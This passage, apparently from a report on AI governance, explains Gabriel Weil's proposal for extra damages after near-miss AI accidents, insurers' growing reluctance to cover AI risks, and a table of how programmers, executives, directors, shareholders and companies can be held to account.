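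The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy for disasters that nobody could insure, in which courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the same carelessness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, and a court could charge the developer for it by adding $10 billion to the damages after a small accident. That is a thousand times the actual harm, but the US Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely exceed nine times the harm. Weil's idea would probably need legislation, and courts would need a credible estimate of the disaster's probability.

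Insurers have mostly become less willing to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let US insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. At least one large insurer, W. R. Berkley, has drafted a much broader exclusion for the policies that protect directors. Specialist firms sell AI insurance, mainly to businesses that use AI, but the cover is usually in the millions of dollars rather than billions. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for AI risks, which is 0.3% of the damage in the example. Insurers' reluctance is some evidence that nobody can yet price these risks well.

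### Who can be made to explain, pay or leave

| | Explain | Pay | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programmer or researcher** | To managers, and to investigators or courts if they demand testimony | Rarely. The employer usually pays, though a court can fine someone who commits a crime, as it did the Volkswagen engineer | The employer can dismiss them, but they have no licence to lose |
| **Executive** | To the board, state investigators and courts | Possibly. Florida has sued Altman personally, but companies and insurers often pay for executives | The board can dismiss them, if staff and investors let the decision stand |
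| **Director** | To whoever elects the board, and to courts if shareholders sue | Usually only for bad faith or disloyalty, and insurance covered the whole Boeing settlement | Whoever elects them can remove them: the Foundation at OpenAI, and the trust for four of the seven seats at Anthropic |
| **Shareholder** | To almost nobody | Up to the value of their shares | They can sell and go whenever they like |
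| **Company** | To attorneys general, courts and, in California, the state office that receives incident reports | Up to what it owns and what its insurance covers | It needs no licence that a regulator could withdraw, but a court can order it to stop a dangerous practice |
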